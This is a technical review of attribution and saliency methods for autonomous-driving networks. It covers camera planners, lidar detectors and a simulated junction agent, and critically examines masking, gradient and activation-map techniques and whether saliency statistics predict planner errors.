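A map over space and time can highlight the pedestrian without showing whether her movement mattered or only her presence. In *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two for networks that recognise human activities. They started with a method that passes relevance backwards from the output to the input, layer by layer. They then removed the motion from the clips and used the result to split each frame's relevance into a spatial and a temporal map, demonstrating this on two clips. *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (2020) extends the separation to several widely used image explanation methods and uses it to measure how far a network relies on static appearance where one would expect it to use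 movement.

*VADR* (Taylor, Hiley and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to video and sound. Its networks process the two streams separately before joining them partway, much as a planner joins camera and lidar features. VADR produces a map for each stream, and the maps show which stream contributed more to the decision and which parts mattered. It also separates changing evidence from constant evidence in both streams. The test task was again activity recognition. *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from DAIS, the defence research programme behind this work, puts the method at technology readiness level 3 to 4, which means laboratory trials. It suggests that the method would also suit other time series. Tesla's input includes audio, so a siren would be an obvious test of the method.

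The separation would be harder in driving video. In activity clips the camera is often still, so anything that moves in the image is moving in the world. From a moving car, the parked van moves across the front-right image faster than the pedestrian does. The method would first have to subtract the car's own motion, which it could estimate from the speed and steering records.

IncX explains detectors, and Bayer's and VADR's maps explain activity classifiers, so none has been shown to work on a planner. The closest thing in Tesla's talks to such a test over time is a simulator. Tesla trained a second network to generate video for all eight cameras from past video and the car's actions, and the driving network drives through the generated scene. Engineers can take a recorded clip and make a vehicle in the next lane cut across while leaving the other traffic unchanged. Elluswamy presents this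 as a way to evaluate new versions of the software. It would also serve as a masking experiment with a realistic baseline. An engineer could remove the pedestrian from the whole clip, so that the driving network's memory builds up without her, and compare the braking with and without her.

The comparison would only be as good as the generated video. In February Elluswamy showed a replay of an old failure, in which the car had passed too close to a pedestrian with a dog, and remarked that the replay was missing the stop sign from the original scene. He considered this unimportant, which may be true for judging the distance to the pedestrian. But in an attribution test, the missing sign would be a second change to the input, so any difference in braking could come from either change.

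## Six-camera planners explained by masking image regions

UniAD, BridgeAD and GenAD are planners trained on nuScenes that use six camera images and no lidar. Anyone can download them, whereas Tesla's driving network and simulator are private. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) masked regions of the images to find out what the planned trajectory depends on, then tested whether the resulting saliency maps can show when a planner is likely to be wrong.

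UniAD falls between modular and end-to-end designs. It detects objects, tracks them and maps the road, but its developers trained these steps to support the final plan. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this approach a conceptual turning point. BridgeAD also uses its earlier predictions and plans, and GenAD treats planning as a generative problem. Because the designs differ, a result that holds for all three is less likely to depend on the details of one design.

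### Superpixels from six cameras

The method first cuts each image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The SLICO algorithm places a regular grid of centres on the image and assigns each pixel to a nearby centre that matches it in colour and position. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats the assignment. Superpixel borders tend to follow edges in the image, so in the dusk scene the pedestrian's coat would probably form one or two superpixels of its own instead of sharing a grid cell with the van. However, a dark coat in front of a dark van could end up in the same superpixel as the van.

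Yang and colleagues pool the superpixels from all six images into one set, $V$, and rank them together. When two cameras show the same pedestrian, the search can therefore hide both views at once.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Let $\hat{y}$ be the trajectory planned from the full images, and $\hat{y}(S)$ the trajectory when only the regions in a set $S$ are visible and a baseline value replaces the rest. The sufficiency score is high if keeping only $S$ preserves the plan:

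$$F_{\text{suf}}(S) = -\lVert \hat{y}(S) - \hat{y} \rVert_2$$

The necessity score is high if removing $S$ changes the plan:

$$F_{\text{nec}}(S) = \lVert \hat{y}(V \setminus S) - \hat{y} \rVert_2$$

The combined score adds the two, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$F(S) = w_1 F_{\text{suf}}(S) + w_2 F_{\text{nec}}(S)$$

The distance between two trajectories here is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. For the two dusk trajectories, one braking at 3 metres per second squared and the other at 1, this distance is 11.8 metres, whereas the average gap was 3.8 metres.

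Suppose that either view of the pedestrian is enough to make the planner brake fully, that nothing else in the images matters, and that both weights are 1. The search then builds up its set like this:

| Regions in $S$ | Sufficiency | Necessity | $F(S)$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −11.8 | 0 | −11.8 | |
| Pedestrian, front view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.8 |
| Pedestrian, both views | 0 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
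| Everything | 0 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 0 |

Each region's attribution is its gain, the amount $F$ rose when the region was added to the set. Both views of the pedestrian score 11.8, and every other region scores zero. Hiding one region at a time would have given both views a score of zero, because the car would have kept braking with the other view still visible.

The gains always add up to the same total, which is the sum of the two weights multiplied by the distance between the plan from the full images and the plan from blanked images. This total measures how much the cameras matter to the decision as a whole.

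### Why the search is greedy

Finding the best ranking would mean comparing every combination of regions. If each of the six cameras had 50 superpixels, a modest number chosen for illustration, there would be 300 regions and $2^{300}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in models that describe pictures in words. Its method, EAGLE, finds the superpixels that led a model to write a word such as "cat". It uses the same pair of scores, with the probability of the word in place of the trajectory distance. EAGLE searches greedily. It tries each region alone and keeps the best, then tries each remaining region together with those already kept, until it has ranked them all. For $N$ regions this takes $N(N+1)/2$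 evaluations, or 45,150 for 300 regions. Each evaluation needs one forward pass for sufficiency and one for necessity.

Yang and colleagues reduce the number of evaluations by searching in two stages. They first merge adjacent superpixels into groups and rank the groups greedily across all six cameras. Then they rank the superpixels inside each group, starting from an image in which all higher-ranked groups are visible. With 30 groups of ten, the group search takes 465 evaluations and the searches inside the groups take 1,650, together about a twentieth of what EAGLE would need. The searches inside the groups can run in parallel because the order of the groups stays fixed.

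Greedy search has a mathematical guarantee if the score has diminishing returns. This means that a region $v$ adds at least as much to a small set $X$ as to any larger set $Y$ that contains $X$:

$$F(X \cup \{v\}) - F(X) \ge F(Y \cup \{v\}) - F(Y)$$

If $F$ also starts at zero and never falls when a region is added, greedy search for $b$ regions reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible value. Adding every region in the best set to the current greedy set would close the gap between their values, so by diminishing returns at least one of those regions closes at least $1/b$ of the gap alone. The greedy choice does at least as well at every step, so after $b$ steps the remaining gap is at most $(1 - 1/b)^b$ of the best value, which is less than $1/e$, or about 37 per cent. Yang and colleagues prove that grouping preserves diminishing returns, so under these assumptions the guarantee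 also covers the choice of groups. However, the guarantee is then relative to the best set of groups, which may be worse than the best set of single regions.

A neural network doesn't have to satisfy the assumption, and neither team claims that its score does. The assumption fails in a small variation on the dusk example, where the pedestrian appears in only one camera, as three superpixels for head, coat and legs, and any one of them makes the planner brake. The first superpixel added to the set raises the score by 11.8 because it is enough on its own. The second adds nothing. The third adds another 11.8 because removing all three hides her from the planner. If they are added in that order, the saliency map would show her head and legs brightly and leave her coat blank, although the planner treats all three alike. Real planners probably respond more gradually, but the guarantee is still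 only a reason to try greedy search, and tests on the planners are needed to show how well it works.

### Faithfulness and running time

Yang and colleagues compared their method with EAGLE and with RISE's random masks on 1,000 randomly chosen nuScenes frames. All three methods used the same superpixels and the same way of masking them.

| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per frame |
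|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| | Yang and colleagues | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| | Yang and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |
| | Yang and colleagues | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |

The grouped search takes between a fifth and a quarter of EAGLE's time but loses some faithfulness. Its scores are much closer to EAGLE's than to RISE's on BridgeAD and GenAD. On UniAD, its insertion score is 0.041 above RISE's and 0.100 below EAGLE's, although Yang and colleagues describe the scores as much closer to EAGLE's on every planner and every measure. EAGLE is greedy too, so a better ranking than any of these may exist, even though they call EAGLE an exact solution and an upper bound.

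The comparison favours both greedy methods because they search for almost exactly what the tests measure, while RISE doesn't. The insertion score is in effect the sum of sufficiency along the ranking, and the deletion score tracks necessity in the same way. RISE optimises neither sufficiency nor necessity. Its lower scores show that it ranks regions less well under this kind of masking, but a different baseline value in the test could narrow the difference.

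The running times make the method a tool for offline analysis. A single UniAD frame takes 21 minutes. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames, half a second apart, so explaining all of them takes

$$6{,}019 \times 1{,}270\ \text{s} \approx 7.6\ \text{million seconds} \approx 88\ \text{days}$$

if one machine works through them in turn. The same job takes about 19 days for BridgeAD and 12 for GenAD, while EAGLE would need 443 days for UniAD. A company with a hundred machines could do the UniAD job in a day. Being faster than RISE means less than it seems, since RISE's running time depends on how many masks the user chooses.

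### Three numbers from each map

Yang and colleagues suspected that a planner is more likely to make a mistake when its decision depends on only a small part of the camera images. A sun reflection or a passing lorry could then obscure most of that part. To test this, they took the absolute value of each pixel's score, divided it by the total so that the scores sum to one, and calculated three statistics.

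Attribution entropy measures concentration over all six images:

$$H = -\sum_{c,u,v} p(c,u,v) \log p(c,u,v)$$

Here $p(c,u,v)$ is the share of the attribution at position $(u,v)$ in camera $c$. If the attribution is spread evenly over $n$ pixels, $H = \ln n$, which is 16.0 for all 8.64 million pixels of the six images and 9.1 for a thousandth of them.

Within-camera variance is the average squared distance, in pixels, between the attribution in an image and its centre of gravity. Cameras with more attribution count for more in the average. Unlike entropy, this variance depends on where the attribution falls in the image. Two small bright patches at opposite edges of an image have low entropy but high variance.

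The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unequally the six cameras share the attribution:

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{c'} |m_c - m_{c'}|}{2C\sum_c m_c}$$

$C$ is the number of cameras, and $m_c$ is the total for camera $c$. The coefficient is 0 when all six cameras have equal shares and 0.83 when one camera has everything. If the front camera has 60 per cent, the front-right camera 20 per cent and the other four 5 per cent each, the coefficient is 0.53.

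The statistics barely overlap. On all three planners, the correlation between any two of them is at most 0.12 in either direction.

### How well the numbers predict mistakes

Yang and colleagues measured risk in two ways. One is the average distance between the planned trajectory and the human driver's path. The other is whether the car would overlap with an annotated obstacle at any planned position. They fitted simple regression models to predict each measure from the three statistics.

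The predicted trajectory error had a weak to moderate rank correlation with the real error, 0.30 to 0.31 on each planner, which leaves most of the variation in error unexplained. For collisions, the AUROC was about 0.77, meaning that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen frame with a predicted collision than to one without about 77% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

The best predictor of trajectory error differed between planners. Entropy had the highest correlation with error on BridgeAD (0.285) and UniAD (0.219), but almost none on GenAD (0.035), where within-camera variance did best (0.298). The Gini coefficient was weak on all three, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.14. An engineer therefore could not apply one planner's warning threshold to another. The idea that narrow evidence causes mistakes would also be more convincing if the same kind of narrowness had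 predicted error in all three planners.

The relationship also held on scenes that were not used to fit the regression. The researchers split the 150 validation scenes at random, fitted the models on 80 per cent of them, tested on the rest, and repeated this 20 times. The correlations were 0.30 to 0.34 and the AUROCs 0.76 to 0.78. The test scenes still came from the same two cities and the same cars, so these results don't show whether the relationship would hold in another country or with another camera layout.

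In the same held-out scenes, the researchers also flagged the tenth of frames with the highest predicted error. Between 40 and 42 per cent of these were also in the tenth with the highest real error, against 10 per cent for random flagging. Thirty held-out scenes contain about 1,200 frames, so an engineer would review 120 and find around 50 of the 120 worst. Flagging twice as many would catch just over 60 per cent of the worst frames, with more than two false alarms for each one caught.

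With a recorded drive, an engineer can find bad plans more easily by comparing the planned path with the one the human driver took, which requires only one forward pass and a subtraction. Checking for collisions requires annotated obstacles, which many recordings lack, so the statistics might save some work there. They would be most useful in a moving car, where nobody knows the right path yet, but Yang and colleagues say their method is too slow for that.

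### Ruling out other explanations

Yang and colleagues tested whether the saliency maps were only a compute-intensive measure of how busy the scene is, since a busy junction might both concentrate the attribution and make planning difficult. They matched each saliency statistic with a control: the number of visible objects, their spread within each image and their imbalance across cameras. Together, the controls predicted collisions with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.64, well below those of the maps. The controls' correlation with trajectory error was 0.14 on BridgeAD, 0.03 on UniAD and 0.23 on GenAD.

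Replacing the saliency maps with RISE's weakened the signal but didn't remove it, with AUROCs of 0.64, 0.65 and 0.73 on BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the greedy search. The drop fits the view that more faithful maps carry more information about risk. But it could also occur because RISE gives a background score even to irrelevant regions, which makes every map look spread out and evenly shared between cameras unless that score is subtracted.

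Ten further controls, described in an appendix, cover the car's speed, nearby objects and approaching traffic. On UniAD, the car's current speed alone correlated with trajectory error at 0.40, higher than the three statistics combined. The statistics still added something, since all thirteen variables together reached 0.48. Speed did not predict UniAD's collisions (AUROC 0.51). Yang and colleagues suggest that they have rediscovered, through their framework, that some planners rely on speed, but this finding comes from the recorded speed and did not require a saliency map.

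On BridgeAD and GenAD, the ten controls together seemed to barely predict trajectory error, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.03. But the GenAD figures look wrong. For collisions, its ten controls together scored 0.477, which is worse than guessing, while speed alone scored 0.648. Adding inputs shouldn't lower the score that much when a model is fitted and tested on the same frames. The fit may have gone wrong, and the controls may be stronger than they appear.

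The researchers left out the length and curvature of the planned path because they consider these too close to the error itself. This leaves turning as a possible confounder. A planner about to turn left may rely on one corner of one image, and it may also make its largest errors on turns. If so, the maps would predict risk because they show that the car is turning, which is already clear from the trajectory.

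The risk measures also have weaknesses because all the tests are open-loop. If a planner waits behind a delivery van that the human driver overtook, it gets a large error even though waiting was safe. Other road users follow their recorded paths regardless of what the car plans, so a predicted collision may be one that a real driver would have braked to avoid. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the AUROC as a safety certificate and recommend closed-loop tests alongside it.

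### What the masks leave in place

The method treats the planner's input as six simultaneous images, but UniAD and BridgeAD also use information from earlier frames. Neither the paper nor its appendices explain how masking handled that information. If masking covered only the newest images, the network's memory still contained the pedestrian, and the saliency maps reflect only what the latest half-second added. If the memory was also masked or cleared, the maps reflect the whole visual history.

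The paper also does not mention motion data. Tang, Feng and colleagues point out in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* that planners of this family often merge the car's own speed and movement into the bird's-eye view early, where the planner can use them as a shortcut. A planner that still receives motion data can continue at its current speed even when its cameras are blank. Its trajectory then hardly changes, whichever image regions are masked.

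Entropy, variance and Gini can't detect how much a planner relies on its cameras overall, because dividing each map by its total removes that information. If blanking all six images shifts one planner's trajectory by 11.8 metres and another's by 10 centimetres, but both maps have the same shape, all three statistics are identical even though the second planner barely uses its cameras. Reporting the undivided total would have shown the difference without extra computation.

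The paper also doesn't give the baseline value, and that choice affects everything else. Greedy search begins with almost the whole scene hidden and, for the necessity scores, also ends that way. None of these planners were trained on images like that. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* reports that when cameras fail, UniAD produces no detections, while another planner, ST-P3, produces noisy hallucinations. If heavy masking has a similar effect, the first few regions in the ranking may be those that restore UniAD's detections rather than those that determined whether it braked or drove on.

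### Painting objects out, and using gradients

Replacing an object with plausible background avoids some of these problems. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, used a generative model to do this for one detected object at a time in 210 front-camera images from nuScenes. They then measured how far the planned path moved in Alpamayo 1, a driving model that combines vision and language. Removing a red traffic light moved the path by an average of 0.76 metres, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. The difference makes sense because a car drives on at a green light, as it does where there is no light.

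With about 15 objects per image, testing only detected objects takes far fewer forward passes than a greedy search. But it leaves out lane markings, kerbs and wet asphalt, which the object detector doesn't recognise. The researchers also set the images from the other cameras to zero, which is unrealistic.

The rankings were also unstable. Alpamayo samples its trajectories at random, and when Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, only 40 per cent of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there. Part of any single ranking is therefore noise, and a saliency map for this kind of planner needs repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

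Their results also show that an object can strongly affect a plan without making it better or worse. Removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's path in 49 per cent of cases. Among the objects with the largest effects, effect size had almost no correlation (0.03) with whether accuracy improved or worsened. Yang and colleagues therefore had good reason to look at how the attribution is distributed instead of how strong it is.

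For live use, Yang and colleagues suggest gradient-based or hybrid methods. A plain gradient would not work with their trajectory distance, but integrated gradients could. That method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per frame, so if each took one second, a UniAD map would take between 20 seconds and five minutes. Memory could be the obstacle. On a seven-billion-parameter image-description model, Chen and colleagues measured 97 gigabytes for a gradient method and 18 for EAGLE, which needs only forward passes.

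*TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to planned trajectories, covering the last input frame from each of seven cameras. It compares two versions of an image encoder on two left turns, one by day and one at night. In one front view, the more compact version's map highlights a pedestrian or cyclist who is less apparent in the other version's map. The paper shows that integrated gradients can be computed for a multi-camera planner. But it compares the maps only by eye, so it gives no evidence that removing the highlighted regions would change the trajectory.

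Masking pixels or taking gradients over them would not be enough to explain a planner that also uses lidar. If the pedestrian were masked out of all six images, the lidar sweep would still include points reflected from her, and the car might brake exactly as before.

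## Lidar detectors explained by removing points

An engineer can also remove the pedestrian from the lidar sweep by deleting her points and rerunning the model. Deleted points don't need to be replaced, whereas removed pixels in an image have to be filled with something, such as grey or a blur. But the remaining points describe a scene that the sensor would rarely record, and lidar networks rearrange a sweep in ways that make some attribution methods difficult to apply. In *OccAM's Laser*, Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022) say they were the first to score individual lidar points by how much a detection depended on them. The resulting maps can show why a system detected the pedestrian, but not why the car braked for her.

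### Points instead of pixels

A lidar sweep is a list of points in no meaningful order, unlike an image, which has a value at every position of a fixed grid. Most of the space around the car contains no points. The laser hits slightly different spots on each rotation, so the 500th point of one sweep does not correspond to the 500th point of the next.

Lidar points get sparser with distance because the beams spread apart. If two neighbouring beams differ by an angle $\alpha$, they hit an upright surface at distance $r$ about $r\tan\alpha$ apart. For beams 0.4 degrees apart, that is 7 centimetres at 10 metres and 35 centimetres at 50 metres. A person 1.7 metres tall therefore reflects about 24 rows of points at 10 metres and five at 50 metres.

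Many detectors first sort the points into voxels, the cells of a 3D grid. PointPillars, a fast detector, uses pillars, which are voxels that span the full height of the grid. A common version for KITTI, a public driving dataset, has pillars 16 centimetres wide and 4 metres tall. The network computes one feature vector per pillar and arranges the vectors into a bird's-eye view, so the pedestrian's head and shoes may share a vector. SECOND, another widely used detector, keeps a 3D grid and processes it with sparse convolution, which skips empty regions.

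### How OccAM's Laser scores a point

OccAM's Laser adapts D-RISE, the masking method that IncX uses for its first frame, by deleting random parts of the sweep.

Dropping each point independently would almost never clear a whole region, such as the side of a car, while leaving the rest intact. The method therefore divides space into voxels 20 centimetres wide and keeps or drops all the points in a voxel together. It rotates and shifts this grid at random before each run, so two neighbouring points share a voxel in some runs but not in others and can still get different scores.

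The share of voxels to keep needs some care. A run gives no information if the detector finds the object however much is missing, or never finds it. A car 10 metres away fills about four times as many voxels as one 50 metres away, so a single rate can't suit both. Schinagl and colleagues set the probability of keeping a voxel at distance $r$ to

$$P(r) = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(r)}$$

where $\rho(r)$ is the average density of occupied voxels at that distance in the dataset, and $\lambda$ adjusts the overall rate. Suppose the near car fills 200 voxels and the far one 50. If the method keeps a tenth of the near voxels and four tenths of the far ones, about 20 remain of each car. The researchers chose $\lambda$ so that 15 per cent of voxels remain at 25 metres. With this rule, the average detection quality across the runs was almost the same at every distance, and one set of runs could serve all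 the objects in a sweep.

The rule doesn't account for objects that are close but mostly hidden. These objects have few points, so deleting most of the points leaves the detector with almost none. Schinagl and colleagues recommend adjusting $\lambda$ individually for such cases. The pedestrian in the dusk scene is one such case as she steps out from behind the van.

After each run, the method compares the original detection with every new one and keeps the best match. A new detection scores zero if it has a different class or doesn't overlap the original box. Otherwise its similarity is

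$$s = c \cdot \max(1-d,\,0) \cdot o \cdot \max(1-|\Delta\theta|,\,0)$$

Here $c$ is the new detection's confidence, $d$ is the distance between the box centres in metres, $\Delta\theta$ is the difference in heading in radians, and $o$ is the overlap between the boxes once their centres and headings are aligned, so that only differences in size affect it. If the detector still finds the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.6, but her box has moved 20 centimetres, has an aligned overlap of 0.8 and has turned 0.1 radians, the similarity is $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.35$.

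A point's score is the average similarity over the runs that kept it, which is the same kind of averaging RISE uses. A point on the pedestrian's shoulder might score 0.30, and a point on a distant wall that has no influence would still get the overall average, say 0.20.

Maps from 100 runs were very noisy. The important regions became visible after 300 runs, which took about 6 seconds with PointPillars. Quality levelled off at around 3,000 runs, which took 50 seconds per sweep on one graphics card. At that rate, explaining every detection in KITTI's 3,769 validation sweeps takes a little over two days, compared with 88 days for the camera frames of nuScenes with UniAD.

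### What the maps showed

PointPillars relied heavily on licence plates to detect cars, because the plates reflect the laser strongly. When Schinagl and colleagues trained it without the reflection strengths, it relied more on the edges of the car. SECOND relied less on the plates and more on the A-pillars, the thin posts beside the windscreen. The roof mattered to every detector they compared, while the doors mattered little. For pedestrians, every detector relied most on the outline of the head and shoulders.

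The maps also helped explain false detections. PointPillars had misclassified a dumpster as a car, and the highest scores lay along the dumpster's upper rear edge. The researchers think this caused the error because the edge resembles a roof rail. PointPillars had also misclassified a trailer as a car, apparently because of the licence plate. An engineer could act on findings like these, for example by testing the detector on cars without plates.

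To test the maps, the researchers deleted points inside the detected boxes in order of their scores. Compared with random deletion, detection quality fell faster when they deleted the highest-scoring points first and more slowly when they started with the lowest-scoring ones. But it never reached zero, even after they had deleted every point inside the boxes. PointPillars had detected cars in some boxes that contained no points from the start, and the maps for those detections highlighted the borders of gaps in the ground points. A car blocks the laser from reaching the road behind it, and the detector had evidently learned that such a gap indicates a car.

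### Why gradients stop at the grid

A gradient map would need one forward and one backward pass where OccAM needs 3,000 forward passes. The obstacle is the step that assigns points to voxels. With voxels of width $w$ starting at $x_{\min}$, a point at position $x$ goes into the cell numbered

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{x - x_{\min}}{w} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the cells are 16 centimetres wide and start at zero, a point at 3.19 metres goes into cell 19, and so does a point at 3.18 metres. At 3.21 metres it would go into cell 20. The cell number therefore has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the borders, where it jumps and has no derivative. Backpropagation can't measure what happens when a point changes cells.

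Some gradient usually still reaches the points' coordinates. PointPillars feeds each point's exact coordinates into the vector for its pillar, but for each feature it keeps only the largest value among the points in the pillar. A point that supplies none of these values gets a gradient of zero, even if it is nearly identical to one that does. Some other detectors record only which cells contain points, so their gradients never reach the coordinates.

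Sparse convolution causes a different problem because it computes features only at or near occupied voxels, and it finds those voxels with a lookup that has no derivative. An empty voxel away from the points has no features and so no gradient, although the detections in empty boxes show that missing points can matter. Even where a gradient exists, it describes only the effect of moving a point slightly, not of removing it.

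Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients is difficult with lidar, because setting all coordinates to zero would place every point inside the sensor. Gu, Abdelzad and Czarnecki (2022), in *XC*, judged that the method's straight-line changes might have no meaning for a point cloud, so they applied it to PointPillars' bird's-eye view of feature vectors instead. They then tested whether the share of attribution inside a predicted box could separate correct detections from false ones. On KITTI, their best attribution score, from plain gradients, had an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.869 for integrated gradients and 0.720 for counting the points in the box. The detector's own confidence was higher, at 0.971, so an engineer using only one check on a detection would have little reason to compute an attribution map.

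Position gradients are difficult but possible to use. In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) computed integrated gradients for PointPillars and SECOND by moving each object's points from a base point to their real positions, then summed the resulting maps over many objects of the same class. The summed map can show which parts of a typical car matter, but it hides whatever was unusual about any one car.

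### Activation maps brought back to points

Another way around the problem is to stop at a layer inside the network, as Grad-CAM and other class activation maps do, so that no derivative with respect to point positions is needed. If the detector is a transformer with lidar cells as tokens, its attention weights are also available. The late layers of a lidar detector usually form a bird's-eye view with coarse cells. If a network reduces a grid of 16-centimetre pillars fourfold, each cell is 64 centimetres wide, enough to hold a whole pedestrian. Copying the cell's score onto its points gives the same value to the pedestrian's head and shoes and to a branch above them. Ordinary convolution can also produce activity in cells without points, which leaves bright patches on the map where the laser recorded nothing.

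Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FFAM*, describe OccAM as pioneering work and set out to improve on it with features from an earlier, three-dimensional layer. Their method factorises the features of each voxel into weights on 64 recurring patterns, such as car corners, and adds up the weights. It multiplies this sum by the size of the gradient for one chosen detection, so that the map concerns the pedestrian and not every object in the scene. To return to the points, it averages the values $M_v$ of up to 16 nearby voxels:

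$$s_p = \frac{\sum_v g(d_{pv})\,M_v}{\sum_v g(d_{pv})}$$

The weight $g$ decreases with $d_{pv}$, the distance in voxels from the voxel that contains point $p$. Two points in the same voxel therefore always get the same score.

Liu and colleagues tested two detectors, SECOND on KITTI and CenterPoint on the Waymo Open dataset. ODAM, shown in the table, is an image method that weights each position in the feature maps by the gradient for a single object.

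| Method | KITTI deletion (lower is better) | KITTI insertion (higher is better) | Waymo deletion | Waymo insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.335 | 0.797 | 0.332 | 0.805 |
| ODAM | 0.134 | 0.885 | 0.252 | 0.853 |
| OccAM | 0.286 | 0.863 | 0.562 | 0.871 |
| FFAM | 0.071 | 0.907 | 0.095 | 0.897 |

FFAM scored best on every measure. Most of its lead on KITTI came from the gradient for the chosen object, which alone scored 0.082 for deletion and 0.909 for insertion. The factorisation mainly moved more of the attribution onto the object. This makes a map easier to read but not necessarily more faithful, because detectors also use the ground around a car. OccAM's poor deletion score on Waymo may partly come from its settings. Liu and colleagues kept the published values, although Waymo's sweeps contain more points.

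They also report that OccAM's highest-scoring point lay inside the correct box for 94.6 per cent of KITTI objects, but that only 2.3 per cent of its total attribution did. OccAM's background score alone would produce such a gap. If 50 points on a pedestrian score 0.30 and 35,000 others score 0.20, her points have only 0.2 per cent of the total even though they score highest. Subtracting the average score before comparing totals would be fairer to OccAM.

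Both methods highlight the head and shoulders of pedestrians, but they agree less on cars. FFAM's average maps for SECOND highlight a car's four corners, and the roof mainly when the detector estimates height, whereas OccAM's give the roof a larger role. An engineer who saw only one set of maps would not know that the result depended on the method.

Researchers have also applied related methods to other lidar and point-cloud tasks. *Towards Explainable LiDAR Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation via Gradient Based Target Localization* (Kuriyal and Kumar, 2024) adapts Grad-CAM to networks that label every point. *MiSS* (2026) searches for the smallest set of regions that preserves a classifier's prediction.

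### What the laser would have hit

Suppose the pedestrian is 12 metres away and the wall behind her is 18 metres away. Without her, the beams that hit her chest would have continued to the wall, and those that hit her legs might have reached the road. A realistic sweep without her would therefore contain about as many points as before, with the chest points moved outwards along their beams to 1.5 times their distance. Deleting her points instead leaves a person-shaped hole in both the wall and the road.

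A detector that uses gaps as evidence may react to that hole. This could also explain why some detections survived when Schinagl and colleagues emptied the boxes. Surrounding objects may have supported those detections, or the deletion may have left the car's shadow in place. In either case, a deletion test can underestimate how much the car's own points matter. The researchers defend dropping neighbouring points together because real objects often hide parts of each other, but a real object in front would add points of its own.

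Deleting points also removes information about empty space, because each point shows that the beam met nothing on its way there. Without the pedestrian's points, the 12 metres in front of her are no longer known to be clear. *What You See is What You Get* (2019) reports that giving a detector this free-space information explicitly made it significantly more accurate on nuScenes.

Moving points to a harmless place works better for isolated objects. Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025), in *XAI for Point Cloud Data using Perturbations based on Meaningful Segmentation*, shift all the points of one part, such as an aeroplane's wings, to a single chosen spot and measure the change in a classifier's score. Earlier methods moved points to the object's centre. Schinagl and colleagues object that the inside of a real car can contain informative points, such as those from a driver whom the laser reached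 through a side window.

The alternative is to fill in the background. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts methods that insert a fixed reference value with methods that average over plausible replacements. The second kind needs a model of how likely each replacement is, and for lidar that model would have to generate walls, hedges and road. *LiDAR-EDIT* (2024) comes close by removing vehicles from nuScenes sweeps and generating the points behind them, although its purpose is to create new data. The true background behind a real car is unknown, so the evaluation hid patches of open background and compared the generated points with the real ones.

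With a series of sweeps, an engineer can also change an object's motion or shape instead of removing the object. *Kinematic Causal Attribution* (Wang, 2026) does this to explain networks that recognise human actions in point-cloud video. Freezing a body part removes its motion but keeps its shape, while replacing it with a point-like clump that follows the same path does the reverse. Wang trained networks on tasks whose classes differed only in an arm's motion or only in its shape. In one network, motion received 86 per cent of the arm's importance on the motion task and 30 per cent on the shape task. In another, the figures were 83 and 60 per cent, so the method did not separate motion from shape cleanly. For the pedestrian, the same replacements could help show whether a network reacts to her walking or to her shape.

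### A driving agent at a junction

OccAM's sampling would also work on a planner if the similarity score compared trajectories instead of boxes. But dropping 85 per cent of the voxels thins out the whole scene, and a planner might slow down for that reason alone. *Carl-Lead* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used a gradient to explain a driving decision directly.

They trained an agent in the CARLA driving simulator to cross junctions without traffic lights. Ten times a second, it picks a target speed of 0, 10, 20 or 30 km/h, and a separate algorithm does the steering. For each speed the network estimates an action value, $Q$, which is the total future reward it expects, with later rewards counting for less. Faster driving earns more reward, and a collision costs 50 points. The agent picks the speed with the highest value, $a^*$, and the saliency map is the absolute gradient of that value:

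$$S = \left|\frac{\partial Q(s, a^*)}{\partial s}\right|$$

The input $s$ is an image, which avoids the problem with point positions. Cai and colleagues mark the cells that contain lidar points on a detailed road map, at 25 centimetres per pixel, and stack three of these frames, covering one second. A bright pixel can therefore reflect the road map as well as the lidar.

Cai and colleagues show the maps for one left turn across other traffic. At 0 and 1.6 seconds, while the agent is slowing down or creeping forward, the brightest areas surround the other vehicles. At 2.3 seconds, when it accelerates into the turn, the brightest areas are scattered along its future route. They conclude that the agent has learned to direct its attention sensibly as the situation changes.

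The pictures show that the action value was sensitive to different areas at different moments, which fits that conclusion. But they cover one episode, and the absolute value hides whether a vehicle raised or lowered $Q$. There was also no test of whether removing the bright areas would change the chosen speed.

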